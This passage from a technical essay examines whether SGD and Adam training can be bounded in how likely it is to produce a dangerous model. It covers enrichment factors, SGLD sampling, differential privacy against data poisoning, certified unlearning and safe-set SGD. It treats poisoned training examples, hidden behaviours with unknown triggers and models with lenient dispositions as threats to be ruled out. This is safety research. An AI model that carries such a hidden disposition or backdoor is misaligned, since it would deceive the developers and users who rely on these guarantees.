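The Bayesian comparison doesn't require SGD to reach equilibrium, and other work suggests that SGD often moves too slowly late in training to do so. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) compares SGD to a particle diffusing through a porous material, which it describes with the local learning coefficient λ. Near a minimum, the volume of models whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as ε decreases. A minimum that curves in all $d$ directions has λ = d/2, and flatter minima have lower values.

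Hennick and De Baerdemacker continued training a small language model, TinyStories-1M, and found that the distance its parameters travelled grew only as $t^{0.33}$, compared with $t^{0.5}$ for Brownian motion. The parameters therefore took about eight times as long to move twice as far. For ResNet18, an image network, the exponent was 0.004, so doubling the distance would take about $10^{75}$ times as long.

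Their theory predicts that SGD's local steady state is a tempered Bayesian posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power that reflects how easily SGD can move through the region. They tested this by training many small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. Before the correction, SGD favoured one cluster of solutions much more than the posterior did. Afterwards, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

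However, the correction has one free parameter, chosen to give the best fit, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. The theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and doesn't cover Adam. The uncorrected result is the relevant one for $C_{\text{bad}}$, because a developer deploys a model that SGD actually found.

In the toy experiments of *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, SGD sometimes ended at the flattest minimum, where the Bayesian posterior concentrates given enough data, but not always. It moved from a sharp minimum to a flatter one when the learning rate was high enough. In a valley that was flat along its length but curved across it, the noise pushed runs from side to side and they zigzagged to the flattest point. But when both minima were flat and one was flatter, no run that started near the less flat one left it during the simulation, even with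 momentum. In that case, where a run ended depended on where it started, regardless of which minimum the posterior favoured.

### Differences between optimizers at equal performance

Solutions with similar test accuracy can differ in ways that matter for safety. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that developers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce. As one illustration, they trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo, an optimizer whose preconditioner also accounts for interactions between parameters. From the same initial weights, the networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks than the others did, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions.

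In a second experiment, networks learned pairs of digits in sequence. Adam forgot the earlier digits much more than Shampoo did, even at lower learning rates, and its representations of different digits were more similar. If answers to different questions rely on more similar representations, one change is more likely to affect many answers. The optimizer may therefore influence how strongly errors correlate, which is the quantity that matters most in the table above. Pascanu and colleagues offer these small experiments as illustrations and didn't measure correlated safety errors.

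In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say that training probably does not sample from the exact Bayesian posterior. They favour a weaker hypothesis, that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the initial probability of the region around it. SGD could then be strongly biased within a region without being biased between regions. They suggest that adaptive optimizers such as Adam partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. If harmful coordination is complicated, and so takes up little volume, Adam would weaken some of the protection that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is supposed to provide. Their suggestion about Adam is a hypothesis about why it sometimes generalizes worse, not a measurement of enrichment.

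### Sampling a loss band with SGLD

Bengio and colleagues propose testing a claimed $R_{\text{shell}}$ by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, possibly with SGLD. They say such a search can refute the claim but can't certify it.

Random initializations won't land in the bands that matter. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights would match the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, with a probability of about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. To get this figure, they move away from the trained weights in random directions until the model's behaviour changes by 0.01 nats, then convert the distances into a volume. The simplest version of the method almost always underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Sampling flat directions more often, using Adam's record of squared gradients, reduces the error.

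The same method could compare the volumes around a safe model and a dangerous one, but a 1% error in the exponent would change the estimated volume by 3.6 million orders of magnitude, while the chatbot illustration involves only 20,000.

SGLD is a natural alternative because, for small steps, it has the stationary distribution described above for Langevin dynamics. With the matching weight penalty, SGLD samples in a narrow band $B$ are distributed almost like initial models conditioned on that band. If SGLD explores the whole band, the fraction of these samples that are dangerous therefore estimates $\nu_0(U\mid B)$.

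That condition is the weak point. Scherlis and Belrose say SGLD would need an unrealistically long time to meet it. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, add that SGLD's usual convergence guarantees fail even for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without a nonlinear step. With two or more layers, the gradient grows faster than the guarantees allow, and a fixed step size can make the sampler diverge far from the minimum.

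Samplers do better near a known solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five of them on deep linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, for which a formula gives the exact value of λ. Each run started at the true solution, with a penalty to keep it nearby. Plain SGLD was accurate on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of runs at those step sizes diverged. Versions with RMSProp or Adam-style scaling were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by λ more reliably. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version, partly because it fails obviously when the step is too large. They think current theory does not explain why local sampling works.

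These tests measure how volume changes around one model, not whether a sampler can find a dangerous model elsewhere in the same band. A red team could build a dangerous model with matching loss and measure λ around it, but λ alone doesn't determine the volume at a realistic ε. The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that predictions based on the limit of small ε and unlimited data can fail badly for large networks. It treats such measurements as informative about the network but not as support for that limit.

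Even a perfect sampler could support only a modest guarantee. If a million independent samples from a band contain no dangerous model, the fraction of dangerous models in that band is below about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. If the same held in every band, keeping the probability of a dangerous model below one in a thousand would require an enrichment factor of at most about 333. The ratios of 58 and 108 from Mingard and colleagues' experiments are below that limit, but developers have no comparable measurement for a large language model.

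### How likely the product is to be small

The best argument for the bound holds even if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is large. A harmful plan may require the Predictor to make thousands of specific errors that serve no purpose in training, while staying accurate elsewhere. If those errors are mostly independent, the plan's probability remains negligible even after an enrichment of $10^{17{,}000}$. Scherlis and Belrose also find that networks that overfit and generalize badly occupy less volume than those that generalize well, so a model with thousands of special exceptions should be at a similar disadvantage. The rough agreement between five optimizers and a Bayesian sampler suggests that changing the optimizer rarely reverses a large difference in volume.

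The strongest argument against it is that a dangerous model needs only one general disposition, such as leniency toward a certain kind of request, that produces the individual errors, rather than thousands of separate exceptions. Such a disposition could be simple, occupy a large volume of parameter space and barely raise the training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ might then be one in a million or higher, and ordinary differences between SGD, Adam and a Bayesian sampler would be large enough to matter.

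Both cases depend on how strongly safety-relevant errors correlate among models of equal loss. For large language models, current evidence favours correlation over independence, since fine-tuning on one narrow task can change their behaviour broadly. Figures like $10^{-20{,}000}$ are therefore untenable as estimates of $R_{\text{shell}}$, though the true fraction may still be small. Researchers could measure these correlations directly by training many small models to the same loss and recording which harmful requests each one wrongly approves.

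## Guarantees proved for the algorithm itself

Developers can avoid the diffusion approximation by changing the training algorithm so that a proof covers its actual steps. Privacy researchers have done this by adding Gaussian noise to SGD. Their theorems bound the probability of any set of parameters, including U, but only relative to that set's probability under training on slightly different data.

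### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result of training. Take two datasets that differ in one example, and let ν and ν′ be the distributions of trained parameters that they produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $A$ of parameters,

$$\nu(A) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\nu'(A) + \delta.$$

When ε and δ are small, someone who sees the trained model can hardly tell whether a particular example was in the training data. The inequality also holds for $A = U$, but δ is added to the bound, like the error in a weak approximation. A common choice is δ = 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, so with a million examples the bound on the probability of U is at least one in a million.

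The Rényi version of the definition avoids this problem. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, measure the privacy loss of order α > 1 by

$$R_\alpha(\nu\,\|\,\nu') = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int\Big(\frac{\nu}{\nu'}\Big)^{\alpha}d\nu',$$

and require it to be at most ε for every pair. At α = 2 this is log(1 + χ²), the divergence that appeared in the discussion of burn-in. Hölder's inequality then gives

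$$\nu(U) \le \big(e^{\varepsilon}\,\nu'(U)\big)^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

With α = 10 and ε = 1, an event with probability $e^{-1000}$ under one dataset has probability at most about $e^{-899}$ under the other, so a very unlikely event remains very unlikely.

This could protect against data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples to push training into U. If training would almost never end in U otherwise, it will still almost never end there after the attacker plants one example. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker plants more, because the usual bound on ε grows with the square of their number. Ten planted examples raise the limit on the probability of ending in U to $e^{-810}$, and with a hundred there is no useful limit.

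But the guarantee doesn't show that ν′(U) is small. A program that ignored its data and always returned the same dangerous model would be perfectly private, with ε = 0. Privacy also limits only the influence of single examples. A model can still learn a bad tendency that thousands of examples support, because removing any one of them changes little.

### Private SGD and private Adam

*Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) describes SGD with added noise as the most common way to train private models. At each step, the algorithm clips every example's gradient to a length of at most $c$, averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $z$ in every coordinate. Clipping only the minibatch average would not be enough, because one extreme example could still determine the average's direction. Apart from the clipping, the algorithm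 is SGLD with noise level σ² = ηz².

To see the privacy cost, suppose each step uses the whole dataset. Replacing one example moves the clipped average by at most $2c/N$, and the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians that far apart is $2\alpha c^2/(N^2z^2)$. The costs of separate steps add up, so after $T$ steps

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\alpha c^2\,T}{N^2 z^2}.$$

If the noise isn't too weak, the bound for random minibatches has the same form up to a constant, because each example is used less often but has more weight when it is used.

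Adam can use the same noisy gradients with the same privacy loss. The sum above already allows for an observer who sees every noisy gradient, and no calculation on those gradients can reveal more about the data unless it uses the data again. Adam's running averages, bias correction and rescaling only use the noisy gradients, as do momentum and weight decay. Adam evaluates later gradients at different parameters, but the privacy loss counted for each step is the same at any parameters. The proof doesn't require convexity, small steps or equilibrium. However, developers have to count every other use of the private data, such as comparing runs on it to choose a learning rate.

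In large models, the noise can be much larger than the gradient. For a billion parameters, a million examples, 10,000 full-batch steps, $c$ = 1 and α = 10, ε = 1 requires $z$ ≈ 0.00045. That is small in each coordinate, but the whole noise vector has a length of about 14, compared with at most 1 for the averaged gradient. Training can still work because the noise averages out over many steps. At η = 0.01, the noise level σ² is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which gives an average excess loss of 0.5 at equilibrium in a billion-parameter bowl.

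A better algorithm can't always avoid this loss of accuracy. Chourasia and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, on the hardest strongly convex problems, every private algorithm has an error of at least order $d/(\varepsilon^2N^2)$, up to a fixed maximum. With a billion parameters and ε = 1, $N$ has to be well above about 32,000 for that error to be small. Noise that differs between directions may help on easier problems. In the experiments in *Privacy Risk for anisotropic Langevin dynamics using relative entropy bounds* (2023), it gave better accuracy at the same level of privacy.

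### Privacy loss that levels off

Adding up the costs is pessimistic if the developer releases only the final model. Chourasia and colleagues bound what the final parameters reveal after noisy gradient descent on the full dataset. They construct a diffusion for each dataset whose distribution matches the algorithm's exactly at the end of every step, so their theorem has no discretization error. It requires curvature between $m$ > 0 and $L$, a learning rate below 1/L and a suitable Gaussian start. In the present notation, for gradients no longer than $c$, the bound is

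$$\varepsilon = \frac{8\alpha c^2}{m\sigma^2N^2}\big(1-e^{-m\eta T/2}\big).$$

A quadratic training loss with curvature $m$ in every direction shows why the privacy loss levels off. Replacing one example moves the minimum by at most $2c/(mN)$. On each of the two datasets, the distribution of the trained parameters settles into a Gaussian around that dataset's minimum, with variance $\sigma^2/(2m)$ in each direction, and further training doesn't move the two Gaussians apart. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between them is at most $4\alpha c^2/(m\sigma^2N^2)$, half the limit in the theorem.

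Chourasia and colleagues give an example with 5,000 training records, $m$ = 1, η = 0.02 and α = 10, in which their bound on privacy loss levels off at 0.016. Adding up the privacy loss from each step instead gives 0.8 after 10,000 steps, but for runs of around 100 steps the sum is smaller than their bound.

Altschuler and Talwar allow minibatches and do not assume strong convexity. They assume that every example's loss is convex, with curvature at most $L$ and gradients no longer than $c$, that $\eta$ is at most $2/L$, and that the algorithm keeps the parameters inside a convex region of diameter $D$. The privacy loss then grows for about $DN/(c\eta)$ steps and then stops growing. This is roughly how long two runs on neighbouring datasets could take to drift to opposite sides of the region. With $D = c = 1$, a million examples and $\eta = 0.01$, the growth lasts 100 million steps, more than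 50 times the length of OLMo's pretraining. Assuming strong convexity shortens this to about $1/(m\eta)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

One part of their argument also helps with U. Under their assumptions, two runs that use the same minibatches and the same noise never move farther apart. Spreading the initial difference evenly over the steps shows that, after diffusion time $t$, the Rényi divergence between runs from any two starting points is at most $\alpha D^2/(2\sigma^2t)$. One of the starts can be a single checkpoint and the other a random draw from noisy SGD's own stationary distribution μ. If $\mu(U) = e^{-a}$ and $b = D^2/(2\sigma^2t)$ is less than $a$, choosing the best α gives

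$$\nu_t(U) \le e^{-(\sqrt a-\sqrt b)^2}.$$

For example, with $a$ = 500 million, $D$ = 1, σ² = 2 × 10⁻⁹ and $t$ = 100, the bound is about $e^{-430{,}000{,}000}$. The bound applies to real minibatch steps and covers a run from a fixed checkpoint, where Oberman's χ² is infinite at the start. It still requires a separate proof that μ(U) is small, which the Gibbs formula doesn't supply.

### Non-convex losses and Adam

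Altschuler and Talwar say that convexity appears essential for bounds that level off. On a loss with several basins, runs on opposite sides of a boundary between basins move apart. A single example could send a run into a different basin early in training, and the final parameters could still reveal that example's influence much later.

*It's Our Loss* (2024) confirms that no result of this kind can hold for every loss. It constructs a non-convex loss for which the final parameters of private SGD leak as much as the complete sequence of parameters would. But Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, prove that the privacy loss levels off for many non-convex losses. They require a bounded region and Hölder-continuous gradients, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant times a power of the distance between the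 points. Both results can be true because these conditions exclude some losses and because a bound can level off at a value too high to be useful.

The contraction proof doesn't cover Adam, even when the loss is convex. If J = θ²/2 and two runs start at 0.1η and −0.1η, an SGD step brings them closer together. Adam's first step moves each one by almost exactly η towards the minimum, so they cross and end up 1.8η apart, nine times as far as before. Chourasia and colleagues' proof doesn't cover Adam either, because it tracks only the distribution of θ under gradient steps with equal Gaussian noise, whereas Adam's next step also depends on $m$ and $v$ and rescales the noise. So the only privacy bound these proofs give for private Adam is the sum that grows with every step.

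### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning removes the influence of a training example after training has finished. Retraining without the example would do this perfectly, but it would take another full training run. In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead continue noisy gradient descent on the edited dataset for a limited number of steps. They count the removal as successful if the Rényi divergence between the resulting parameter distribution and the one retraining would give is at most ε in both directions.

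They first prove that their algorithm has exactly one stationary distribution at its actual step size, even if the loss is not convex, provided its gradient is continuous and the parameters stay in a bounded region. If training has reached that distribution, changing one of $N$ examples moves the target by a divergence ε₀ of order at most 1/N². Each unlearning step then reduces the remaining divergence. For a strongly convex loss, $K$ steps reduce it to roughly

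$$\varepsilon \approx e^{-2m\eta K/\alpha}\,\varepsilon_0.$$

The experiments used logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained network. Removing one example took a single step and gave accuracy similar to retraining for 10,000 steps. Removing 100 examples at once took up to about 2,500 steps.

For non-convex losses the guarantee is far too weak to use. The number of steps it requires can contain a factor of $e^{4r^2/(\eta\sigma^2)}$, where $r$ is the radius of the allowed region. With $r = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.0018$ (the noise in several of the experiments), that factor is about $e^{222{,}000}$. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that these constants aren't tight enough for practical use.

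*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also runs extra Langevin steps on the remaining data, but bases the noise on how sensitive training is to the particular example being removed, so removing an example with little influence requires less noise. Its main analysis uses full gradients, and an appendix extends the method to minibatches used in a fixed cycle.

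Developers could use certified unlearning to remove the influence of poisoned examples or documents about weapons. But it guarantees only that the model behaves like one trained without them. If training on the remaining data would still produce the same dangerous ability, the unlearned model would have it too.

### Keeping SGD inside a safe set

*Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) proves that ordinary SGD, with no added noise, can stay inside a safe set for a complete run. SGD minimizes $F = f + \gamma p$, where $f$ is the average loss and $p$ measures the risk of a rare catastrophe. The weight $\gamma$ is about 1 divided by the risk at the best solution, so that both terms matter there. The safe set contains all parameters for which $F$ is at most twice its starting value.

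Inside this set, Lam and Meesena bound both the curvature and the gradient noise. They use these bounds to show that, with a small enough learning rate, a step from inside the set lowers $F$ and so stays inside, unless the noise is unusually large. The failure probabilities over $T$ steps sum to at most κ if the noise variance is below a constant times κ/T.

This bound covers every step of a run, while Oberman's covers one chosen time. But it holds only with an ordinary statistical probability, such as 99%. The noise variance is proportional to 1/B, so the batch size B has to grow in proportion to T/κ. Reducing the failure probability κ from 1% to one in a million therefore takes batches 10,000 times larger, and reducing it to $e^{-1000}$ would take impossibly large batches.

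The theorem also has demanding conditions:

- $F$ has to be convex.
- The risk at the starting point can't be exponentially larger than at the best solution. From an unsafe start, the gradient can be so large that a normal step overshoots badly, while a step small enough to be stable makes almost no progress.
- The developer needs low-variance estimates of the gradient of $p$. These usually come from simulating the rare event more often than it really occurs and reweighting the results. In one test, SGD without such estimates needed batches 10,000 times larger to be equally stable.

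Lam and Meesena showed how much the starting point matters by using SGD to estimate an extreme quantile of a normal distribution. SGD converged reliably from the safe side of the quantile with a well-chosen learning rate, but from the other side it failed at every learning rate they tried unless it started very close to the quantile.

To apply the theorem to U, a developer would need a formula or simulation for $p$ that makes $F$ more than twice its starting value throughout U. That may be possible for a known failure, such as a collision in a driving simulator, but not for a hidden behaviour whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

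### Adding noise to protect against the unsafe region

A developer could also add noise to make the Gibbs-based bounds apply. Even a little Gaussian noise gives SGD's distribution a density, which removes one obstacle to Oberman's discrete-time bound. But the stationary distribution is close to the Gibbs distribution only if the added noise is much stronger than the minibatch noise in every direction, so σ² must be well above η times the largest eigenvalue of Σ.

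For a convex loss, the energy-barrier argument works only if the noise level σ² is below 2Δ/d. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, Δ is 0.1 and the minibatch variance in the noisiest direction is also 0.1. For the added noise to have ten times the variance of the minibatch noise in that direction, σ² must equal η, so η must be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. One unit of diffusion time would then take more than five billion steps. Batches a thousand times larger would allow a learning rate a thousand times higher, but training would still process the same number of examples per unit of diffusion time.

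The high-noise form of Oberman's bound improves with more noise, but the added noise reduces accuracy. In a round bowl, more noise moves the equilibrium shell outward, so the parameters are less likely to be in a fixed ball around or near the minimum. Doubling the shell's radius requires four times the noise level, which also quadruples the average excess loss.

A developer can add the noise to the gradient before Adam rescales it. If noise of standard deviation $z$ dominates every coordinate, $\sqrt v$ is close to $z$ everywhere and the preconditioner is almost constant. For small steps, the simplified Adam model then has a Gibbs stationary density, proportional to $e^{-2J/(\eta z)}$. The noise therefore removes Adam's main departure from Langevin dynamics, but also the coordinate-by-coordinate adaptation that is the reason for using Adam.

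Bengio and colleagues suggest that controlled noise might also dilute an accidental concentration on dangerous models, but they say its effect on the enrichment factor "requires theoretical and empirical study."

The earlier example with 10,000 flat parameters, where SGD lingered in the dangerous ranges because its noise was weakest there, shows how this could work. Adding equal noise everywhere makes the total noise more even:

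| Added noise variance, relative to the minibatch noise outside the dangerous range | Enrichment factor at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | $10^{17{,}011}$ |
| Equal | $10^{2{,}925}$ |
| 10 times | $10^{405}$ |
| 100 times | $10^{42}$ |

The enrichment nearly disappears only when the added noise is far stronger than the natural noise. In this example the added noise doesn't raise the loss, because the loss is flat along all 10,000 parameters, but in a real network the same noise would also disturb the parameters that matter for accuracy.

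Noise is less effective against enrichment caused by unequal learning speeds. In the earlier example with two prediction errors, adding mean-zero noise leaves both average speeds unchanged, so a run that stops early still tends to keep the error that shrinks more slowly.
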